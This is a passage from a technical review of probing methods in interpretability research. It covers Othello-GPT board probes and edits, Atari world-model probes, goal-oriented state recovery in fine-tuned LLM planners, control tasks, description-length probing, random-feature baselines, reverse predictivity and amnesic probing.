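D5 is black in the last three positions, but its label switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour is the product st, with +1 for black. No weighted sum a·s + b·t + c can equal this product. The sum's values at (s, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, and so do its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whereas the product's values add up to 2 for the first pair and −2 for the second. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even if s and t are both linear in the activations.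 A nonlinear probe can multiply s and t, which is probably why the original nonlinear probe worked.

With the new labels, linear probes got 91% of squares right in the earliest activations tested and 99.6% near the end of the network, slightly better than the nonlinear probes did with colour labels. Always choosing the likeliest colour for each square and turn gets 62%. Nanda and colleagues also report about 35% for linear probes on a random network, but always guessing "empty" does better than that. The 73% that Li, Hopkins and colleagues found for such a network is a safer baseline, and probes on the trained network still score far above it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same relabelling, and its linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer network.

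The network had the information, but the 2022 linear probes missed it because they were trained to label discs as black or white. The rules for a legal move are the same for both sides, so a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, unless the experimenter has tried other reasonable ways of describing it.

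### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether the network used its representation of the board. They changed the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting as errors both illegal moves that were predicted and legal moves that were missing. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

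Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αp, where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and α sets the strength. This left 0.10 errors. Removing a disc from the board left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit. The predictions changed as the rules require, which is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves.

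The network's internal board does not explain everything it does. In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board still worked in endgames, with 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

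In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report from a University of Chicago research fellowship, Baldwin found that editing one square can also change others. In one example, he flipped the disc on the corner square A1, which should not have affected the legal moves. According to the probe, the disc on B2 flipped too, and the network gave low probability to B4, a move that was legal on the intended board but not on the board the probe now showed. Baldwin could not tell whether the network itself mixes neighbouring squares or the probe had learned that neighbouring squares tend to match.

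He also tried replacing the whole board. He used the inverse of the linear probe to compute an activation vector for a position from a different game, then overwrote the network's own vector with it. The network still mostly separated legal from illegal moves for the new position. The swap worked best after the fourth or fifth layer, although the probe was most accurate at the sixth.

In his most useful experiment, Baldwin generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move ranked highest for that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A linear probe on a new network trained on these games identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on the original network, which had never seen such players, reached 93%. Most of the signal therefore came from the position of the discs. The remaining gap could mean that the new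 network represented player type separately, but edits gave little support for this. They could change the top move, but the original top move always stayed more likely than most others, and Baldwin never completely reversed the preference. The edits also disturbed the network's representation of the board, which later layers then repaired. These results are mostly single examples, but they show that a highly accurate probe can give poor control over the variable it predicts.

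Othello-GPT is one small network, so its result may not hold for others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and they regard this as much stronger evidence than the earlier work. But their method aligns the models' features with one another, not with the true board. The result is therefore good evidence that different architectures learn similar features, but weaker evidence that those features represent the board. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists similar studies of chess, checkers and mazes.

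### Place and date in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark used the same design to probe for place and date in Llama-2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) groups these results with Othello-GPT as examples of language models forming representations "far richer than their token-level objective requires". Neither result supports this very well, because predicting legal Othello moves usually requires knowing most of the board, and the probes for place may be recovering little more than the country.

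Probe results are also easier to check for Othello than for text. A list of Othello moves allows exactly one board, so every mismatch is an error by the network or the probe, whereas a place name may belong to several towns. If someone edits Othello-GPT's internal board, the rules determine exactly which moves should follow, but no such rules determine how a sentence about Lagos should continue if Lagos were a thousand kilometres further east. Heinzerling and Inui avoided this problem by asking the model directly for a longitude or a year, but that tests only whether the direction affects answers to that question.

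### Object positions in game simulators

IRIS and DIAMOND are networks that simulate Atari games so that a game-playing program can practise inside them. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), the IRIS player needs only two hours of real play because it learns from millions of simulated games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image.

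Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, took 10,000 frames each from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Pong. He read the true positions from the game's memory and fitted ridge regressions to the activations at each layer. These are the R² scores for Breakout, using the best layer of each simulator:

| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
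|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score results are not evidence about the simulators, since a linear probe can recover both from the pixels. The ball result looks stronger, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline scores are so far below zero, which usually indicates overfitting. The random network scored −1.14 even on the paddle, although its input shows the paddle clearly. A probe with a heavier regularization penalty might have done better on both baselines.

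It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to predict the game. In IRIS, probes on the part that compresses single frames already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer that predicts what happens next scored only 0.85. Zhang suggests that the first part handles space and the second handles change over time. That is plausible, but he probed for positions in single frames, which could not test it. The ball's velocity would have been a better target, because velocity affects the next frame but does not appear in the current one.

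The form of the probe also mattered a great deal in DIAMOND. At one of the simulator's later stages, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a nonlinear one scored 0.91. Scores for ball position were higher on Pong, at least 0.95 for both simulators, perhaps because the picture is simpler.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more (r = 0.97). This is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

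### The whole state or only what the goal needs

These studies chose variables that mattered for the task and usually found them. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, asked whether language models also keep the parts of the world that the task does not need. In one of their puzzles, five containers stand in a row:

| Container | Contents now | Contents wanted |
|---|---|---|
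| Bucket A | car, key | car |
| Basket A (agent here) | creature, letter | creature |
| Basket B | beer | nothing |
| Crate A | coat | coat, beer |
| Basket C | crown | crown |

The agent can move one step left or right, grab an object from its current container, or put one down there. Any object that isn't in the target arrangement should end up in the agent's hands, so here the agent must collect the key and the letter and move the beer. The best next action is to grab the letter.

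A model could summarise this situation in more or less detail. Li, Cao and Cheung borrow three levels of summary from the theory of reinforcement learning, each defined by which states it may treat as the same:

- A summary that can predict the world may merge two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. It can drop the containers' names but must include the location of every object.
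- A summary that can value actions may merge two states if Q*(s, a) is the same in both for every action a, where Q* is the total reward from taking a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It can drop the crown, which never needs to move.
- A summary that can only choose the next action may merge any two states with the same best action. "Grab the letter" is enough.

They built two sets of puzzles, each with 50,000 training examples. GRIPPER has containers in a row, as above, and COOK has food in a grid of rooms. Given two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B solved 3% of GRIPPER puzzles. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, it solved 88% of them and 85% of COOK puzzles. They then fitted small nonlinear probes to the activations at the latest token, which the model uses to choose its next action.

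Their score is the recovery rate, 100 × (F − β)/(1 − β), with negative values set to zero. F is the probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, and β is the F1 score of guesses made in proportion to how common each answer is. These are the recovery rates for Llama-2-13B:

| Variable | Coarsest summary that needs it | GRIPPER, prompted | GRIPPER, fine-tuned | COOK, fine-tuned |
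|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | none | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| Contents of every container | predicting the world | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent's location | valuing actions | 17 | 98 | 99 |
| Objects in the agent's hands | valuing actions | 32 | 29 | 37 |
| Objects within reach | valuing actions | 44 | 91 | 90 |
| Containers still to visit | valuing actions | 0 | 59 | 55 |
| Next object to handle | choosing the next action | 12 | 80 | 75 |
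| Direction of that object | choosing the next action | 18 | 92 | 88 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the recovery of most variables that help to reach the goal and hardly changed recovery of the rest. Mistral and Llama-3 showed the same pattern. Probes could also recover the objects within reach and, to some extent, the containers still to visit, so the models kept more than the bare minimum. But the probes could barely recover where all the objects were, which a model needs to predict the effects of arbitrary actions.

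Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, Li, Cao and Cheung gave the objects colours. When colour was irrelevant to the task, the probes recovered nothing about it. When the task required painting objects a different colour, the recovery rate for which colours a nearby object did *not* have rose from 0 to 38, but the rate for its actual colour was only 2. In the second, they added random legal moves to the training examples, in case optimal solutions had taught Llama-3-8B too little about the world. The average recovery rate for the variables needed to predict the world fell slightly, from 31 to 27.

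However, information missing from the latest vector may still be available to the transformer at earlier tokens. In the same study, Li, Cao and Cheung also gave their probes the vectors from the places where the prompt mentioned each object. From these alone, the probes recovered the current contents of the containers at a rate of 96, and adding the latest vector lowered this to 93. For objects within reach, adding the latest vector raised the rate from 42 to 92. So the fine-tuned model still kept the crown's location in the activations that describe the crown, and the latest vector held only what was needed for the next action. Keeping the information is much better for reuse than losing it, but these results don't show whether the model could use it in a new task.

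Li, Cao and Cheung also argue that Othello cannot be used to distinguish a general world model from a goal-oriented one, because one can reconstruct most of the board from the set of legal moves. This seems too strong. With ten empty squares, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of legal moves, but vastly more ways to colour the 54 discs. Probes recover nearly all of these colours, so Othello-GPT's activations contain more information than the model needs to predict the next move. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because almost any disc may affect some later move, and training rewards predicting those moves too. The container puzzles are a better test because the crown never matters in them.

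In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. Some copies learned from near-optimal plans, some from random walks, and some from random walks that never returned to an earlier state. Almost all copies that wrote only actions solved nearly every new problem of the same size. In the middle and later layers, linear probes separated valid from invalid next actions almost perfectly, whichever plans the model had learned from.

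Probes for the state of the world detected perfectly whether the robot's arm was empty but were poor at identifying which block was on which. That is odd if models keep the information required for the goal, because the goal is a particular stack of blocks. Emami and colleagues suggest that the probes did poorly because they had few positive examples of any one block resting on another. The information could also have been at other tokens, as in the container puzzles.

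The training plans strongly affected the models' outputs. Models trained on random walks ranked every valid block-stacking action above every invalid one in 80% of cases. Models trained on near-optimal plans did so in only 9%, although their activations still separated the two kinds of action. This is expected because any valid action may come next in a random walk, and models trained on them learn this. But ranking valid actions first did not help with harder problems. When the number of blocks rose from at most five to six, the random-walk models reached none of the goals, while those trained on near-optimal plans reached 59% and those trained on walks without repeats reached 53%. Validity remained easy to decode in all three kinds of model.

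### What a known world makes testable

When researchers know the true state, they can probe for variables that the network has no reason to keep, such as the position of the crown. If probes score low on these variables, high scores on others are more informative. This check is harder with an ordinary language model, because it is hard to name a fact about a city that could never help predict any text. Researchers can also check an edit against the rules of a known world, which makes the Othello edits more convincing than those for longitude or the Atari ball.

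Experimenters still choose which variables to probe for, based on how they describe the world. In 2022, a linear probe missed a linear representation of an Othello board because the experimenters had described the board in an ordinary way. The edits tested Othello-GPT only on the task it had learned, so they show that it uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, but not that it could use the same representation to count the discs or work out who is winning.

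## Control experiments: when a successful probe shows little

A probe can score well even if training taught the network nothing about the variable. The probe may have learned to compute the variable by training on the experimenter's labels. The input may already have contained the variable, and the network only passed it along. Or the activations may be so rich that a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any variable. Ruling out one explanation doesn't rule out the others, so each needs its own control.

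### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They used part-of-speech tags, the labels such as "noun" or "adverb" that linguists attach to words. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 that computes two layers of context-dependent vectors on top of fixed word vectors. For their control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "river" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise the word from its activations and remember which tag it drew. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones:

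| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. On a harder task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a nonlinear probe got 92.3% of the real labels right and 93.0% of the random ones.

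The mistakes suggest a further problem with large probes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them, in which case the category existed only in the probe.

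Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor imitation of the real one because its random tags ignore context. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag.

The score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to get the tags from a language model. It reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels, when in fact they can if they make the word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang offer the same explanation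 for one of their own results. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to recover from the second layer.

Hewitt and Liang also probed a network whose context-dependent layers were untrained, and the linear probe's selectivity was 20.6. High selectivity is therefore not a reliable sign that a representation encodes the property, although a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats it as one.

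Control tasks are more useful when they target a specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning work when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B on a measure of ranking accuracy where chance is 0.5.

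Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations. Suppose a sender who knows all the labels wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99.

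The receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, however. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block and use it to encode the next, larger block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain. The total cost is

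L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1),

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe finds it early and the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it keeps meeting words it has not seen, and the total stays high.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
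| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

Sending the same tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Another version of the method removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the model's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

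### Variables that the input already contained

Description length measures how easily a probe can find a variable, but the variable may have been just as easy to find before the network processed the input. The control is to fit the same probe to the raw input, to the network's embedding table (the fixed vector it starts with for each token), or to word vectors built from co-occurrence. Barenholtz made this kind of comparison for longitude, and the pixel baseline for the Atari paddle showed that the raw input could explain the probe's success.

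Some variables need this control much more than others. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted grammatical properties from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. A linear probe got the part of speech right 63% of the time, but its R² for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree was only 0.03. A probe that finds tree depth in a language model is therefore unlikely to be inferring it from the identity of single words.

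Training also shapes the embedding table, so a variable found there may still be something the network learned, though only as a fixed association with each token. A forum post from 2026 describes small transformers trained on seven kinds of sequence, including routes through the streets of London, Manhattan and Boston. The author copied activations from one route into another and measured how strongly the model then behaved as if it were at the location they came from. The strongest effect was 0.94, but copying the embeddings alone produced about 0.74. Most of the apparent map was therefore information about which street points tend to occur together.

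The same author preregistered predictions for two other kinds of sequence, and both predictions failed. In one, a probe late in the path could still detect a maze's starting cell with 20% accuracy, against 5% on an untrained network, although the next step doesn't depend on that cell. The author attributes this to transformers copying distinctive early inputs forward whether or not they are useful. These are one person's results on networks with at most 13 million parameters, and the city result was not among the preregistered predictions, so they are better treated as a warning than as evidence about large models.

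Even successful reuse does not always show that a network computed a variable. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) revisits an experiment from Orhan and Ma (2017). A network received noisy signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, both responding to the same hidden quantity, and learned to estimate that quantity. An ideal observer would compute a posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible value and so also expresses how reliable the estimate is. The training loss scored only the estimate. Orhan and Ma then froze the trained hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that received a third signal. The larger network combined all three signals optimally, which it could do only if the hidden layer preserved information about reliability.

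Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a hidden layer that merely copied its input would pass the same test, because the posterior depends only on the input. They call the mistake of relying on that test the readout fallacy. Their own test, the functional information bottleneck, requires that one probe can recover the posterior from the hidden layer and that another *cannot* recover the input. On this task, trained networks generally met the first condition but not the second, because probes could recover their inputs about as well as those of the copying network. The same happened when the network had to estimate the sum of two hidden quantities. In a third task, recurrent networks tracked a moving quantity over 40 steps. They discarded some older inputs, but probes recovered the posterior less well from them than from a network that simply stored recent inputs.

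The second condition is too strict as a test of reusability, because a network that keeps both the posterior and the input can serve more future tasks than one that discards the input. Kalburge and Lengyel also use a weaker standard, which lets the network keep the input as long as a linear readout can recover the posterior and ignore everything else. The results were mixed. When both signals came from one quantity, the copying network also met this standard. In the sum task, the trained network's posterior was more linear than the copying network's, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller than before training. In the tracking task, there was little sign of a linear posterior.

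Each of these small networks learned one task, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem also gives no reason to expect a shared representation in that case. But the copying network is a useful baseline for any transfer experiment, because it shows how much of the success is possible with the input alone.

### Untrained networks and random features

Hewitt and Liang's untrained network did well on accuracy too. A linear probe on it got 96.3% of the real tags right, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov ran a similar comparison by keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and giving everything above them random weights:

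| Labels | Word vectors only | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 kilobits | 95.7%, 294 kilobits | 97.8%, 192 kilobits |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 kilobits | 77.6%, 1,081 kilobits | 86.4%, 570 kilobits |

For parts of speech, the random layer achieved over 60% of the trained layer's saving in description length. Even a random mix of the neighbouring words carries a lot of information about a word's part of speech, since a word after "the" is probably not a verb. For types of phrase, the random layer achieved only about 12% of the saving, so most of that saving came from training.

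Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use an older theory of random features to explain why untrained networks can do so well. Imagine an endless supply of random features ψ, each computing some number from the input x. Suppose that a variable z is an average of these features, each with its own weight β:

z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ_ω(x)],

where ω stands for the random settings of one feature. A network with d random features contains only a sample from the supply. But averaging over a sample approximates the full average, and the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R limits the typical size of the weights. The sample average is a weighted sum of activations, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. For m variables, the total squared error is below ε with probability at least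 1 − δ once

d ≥ mK²R²/(εδ).

A wide enough random network will therefore give a linear probe an R² close to 1 for any variable that satisfies the assumption. How wide it must be depends on R, which can be very large for variables that are complicated functions of the input. Given this proposition, it is unremarkable that a probe can find a large object's position in a picture. The proposition weakens the Othello-GPT result much less, because the same kind of probe that worked on the trained network did badly on an untrained one.

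### Measuring a variable's share of the activations

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of network that a linear probe can't tell apart. In one, the variables account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, they are a small part of a rich mixture. They define a *linear world model* as the first kind:

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x).

Here f(x) is the activation vector, z̃ contains the latent variables, transformed to have unit variance and no correlation, μ is a constant and ε is everything else. The residual ε must be uncorrelated with the latents, and its variance must be at most a small fraction σ² of the variance the latents contribute. This is much stricter than Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which requires only that a simple map recover the variables.

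Their first diagnostic, reverse predictivity, predicts the activations from the latent variables and reports the share of activation variance explained, the reverse R². Suppose the activations have 10 units of variance. Two latent variables contribute one unit each, each along its own direction, and the other eight units are unrelated to them. A probe can read off the two directions and ignore the rest, so the ordinary, forward R² is 1. But the latents can predict only 2 of the 10 units, so the reverse R² is 0.2.

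A value of 0.2 means different things depending on where the other eight units lie. With r latent variables, no linear prediction can explain more variance than the activations have along their r largest directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the reverse R² by this ceiling. Spectral concentration, another of their diagnostics, takes the same r directions, rescales each to equal variance, and reports the average share of each that the latents explain. These are the results for two versions of the example:

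| Where the other eight units lie | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two directions, with variances 5 and 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| In 80 directions, with variance 0.1 each | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the network mostly represents something else. In the bottom row, the two latents stand out most in the activations, although most of the variance is scattered elsewhere.

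The remaining diagnostic is transfer. If a network represents position itself, a probe fitted to pictures in one visual style should also work on pictures in another. This comes closest to testing reuse, although it applies the probe to new conditions without having the network perform a new task.

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the diagnostics on a simulated case where they knew the answer. They drew two latent numbers at random, turned them into 256 waves with random frequencies, and fed the waves to a network with 1,024 activations. One version had random weights. Two others learned to output the latents through a linear readout, either with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or without it. All three had a forward R² of essentially 1. The reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay, 0.7841 without it and about 0.2 for the random network. The difference probably arises because reading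 a variable from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalizes these, so the network gives the latents more of the variance.

Training targeted the latents in both trained networks, so the simulation doesn't show that a linear world model can arise for variables that weren't targeted. It also showed a weakness in spectral concentration as a measure, because even the random network reached 0.71 at this width.

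### SVG-World and other tests of vision models

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of 10,000 underwater scenes and 10,000 Western scenes. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and a program draws the same layout in either style from a list of numbers. The probes had to recover 12 of them, the two position coordinates of each figure. The models included DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, DeiT and ResNet-50, which learned to classify images, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Each pair of numbers below gives the trained network first and an untrained copy second:

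| Source of the features | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
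| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | – | – |

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models lie between the two extremes. Training raised the reverse R² of the six transformers (every model here except ResNet-50) about tenfold, but the positions still accounted for only about a third of the possible maximum. The forward scores alone would have understated the effect of training, and they also depend on the probe's settings. The untrained DINOv3 base model scored only 0.33 when the probe's penalty on large weights was fixed instead of tuned.

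The pixel baseline weakens this conclusion. A linear probe on shrunken copies of the images recovered the positions better than a probe on any network did, and the positions took up a larger share of the ceiling in the pixels than in any of the transformers' summary vectors in the table. (Averaging the DINOv3 base model's vectors over the whole image gave 0.47, slightly more than the pixels.) Each figure moves only within its own lane, which makes its position easy to read from the pixels. So the transformers had mostly not made position more prominent than it was in the input. An untrained network may have scrambled information that the trained one preserved.

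Transfer between styles is better evidence that training added something, because the pixels of an underwater scene and a Western scene differ so much. The trained DINOv3 clearly beat its untrained copy, CLIP barely did, and ResNet-50 did worse than its untrained copy, though Kutluozen and colleagues consider that copy an unreliable control. Even DINOv3 lost most of its accuracy between styles. The base model's R² fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, even after rescaling the probe's output to suit the new style. Some of the position code therefore carries over between styles, but much of it is specific to one style.

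An untrained network can also score better than a trained one on these diagnostics. On 3D Shapes, a standard set of pictures of one object in a plain room, the DINOv3 base model and its untrained copy both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained model and 0.67 for the untrained one. The pictures contain so little that a few simple variables explain most of the variation in the pixels (the reverse R² on raw pixels was 0.84), and a random network's representations stay close to its input. The result also depended on how the experimenters coded the variables, because the trained model scored slightly higher when they coded each hue as a plain number instead of a point on a circle.

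Results were clearer for photographs. In 20,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses, the attributes accounted for 28–36% of the ceiling in trained models and 7–11% in untrained ones.

A simpler test with cartoon faces shows which variables linear probes can recover from an untrained network. Probes on an untrained DINOv3 recovered the face's position, size and skin colour with an R² above 0.85, about as well as on the trained model. For eye shape, mouth shape and eye colour, the R² was at most 0.23 on the untrained network and 0.67 to 0.99 on the trained one. When a picture contained two faces, the R² for each variable stayed below about 0.45 even on the trained model, because the linear probe couldn't reliably match features to the right face.

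### Predicting activations from several variables at once

Shen and colleagues developed a similar method, the encoding probe, which predicts activations from many variables together, then repeats the prediction with some left out. They measure unexplained variance, 1 − R². If it rises when they remove a group of variables, that group contributed something the others couldn't replace. This helps separate the contributions of overlapping variables, such as country and longitude, which reverse predictivity doesn't do. Predicting a language model's activations from both, then from country alone, would show how much longitude contributes beyond country.

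Ordinary probes on the best layers of wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures can't be compared, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. In the encoding probe, the speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker did.

The contrast was sharpest in a copy that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its last layers, the full set of variables explained almost all the variance. When speaker identity was removed, the remaining variables explained almost none, while removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe still recovered the speech sounds from those layers with above-baseline accuracy.

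They also tested whether grammatical information in BERT, an early transformer for text, is only a side effect of word identity. When they removed the grammatical variables but kept fastText vectors for the words, the unexplained variance rose, so grammar seems to explain some variance that word identity does not. However, fastText vectors represent words imperfectly, so the grammatical variables may have captured word information that the vectors missed.

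Comparisons between different groups of variables are less reliable, because a larger group can explain more just by being larger. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution to wav2vec2's activations fell to about 57% of its original value.

### Small and curved encodings

A variable with a small share of the variance can still be useful, because a later layer can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. The readout in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation could do this without weight decay. A general-purpose network also has to represent many variables, and if it represents 100 unrelated ones, their average share can't exceed 1%. This may be why positions could be decoded better from the larger DINOv3 models than from the smallest one, even though they accounted for less of the variance in the larger models. Kutluozen and colleagues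 accept that their measures undervalue variables on weak or rarely active directions, and that there is good reason for a general-purpose network not to be a linear world model of any short list of variables.

The measures also score curved encodings too low. Suppose a network represents an angle θ with only two activations, cos θ and sin θ. Its activity depends only on the angle, but a straight line fits a circle badly. For angles spread evenly between −180° and 180°, the reverse R² is 3/π², or about 0.30, and the forward R² is about 0.61. Using the cosine and sine as the latent variables would raise both scores to 1, but the experimenter would have to know in advance that the encoding is circular.

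Low scores therefore rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but the network may still have a representation that it can use or reuse. Kutluozen and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that if a network scores low, edits along its probe directions will work on familiar inputs but become less reliable on new combinations and conditions.

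## Interventions: whether the network uses what a probe finds

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a variable by editing the network's activations, as with Othello-GPT's board. The edit can delete the variable or replace its value.

### Deleting a variable

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. If it does, deleting the grammatical information should make its predictions worse. To delete part of speech, for example, they fitted a linear classifier for it and removed the component of each activation vector that affects the classifier. For a classifier with a single direction w, the new vector is

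h′ = h − (wᵀh / wᵀw)w.

A new classifier can usually still find some trace of part of speech in h′. So they fitted another classifier, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common tag. Then they passed the cleaned vectors to the part of BERT that chooses a word.

Deleting directions can do damage whatever they contain, so for comparison they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's training task is to fill in hidden words, which it did correctly about 57% of the time before any deletion:

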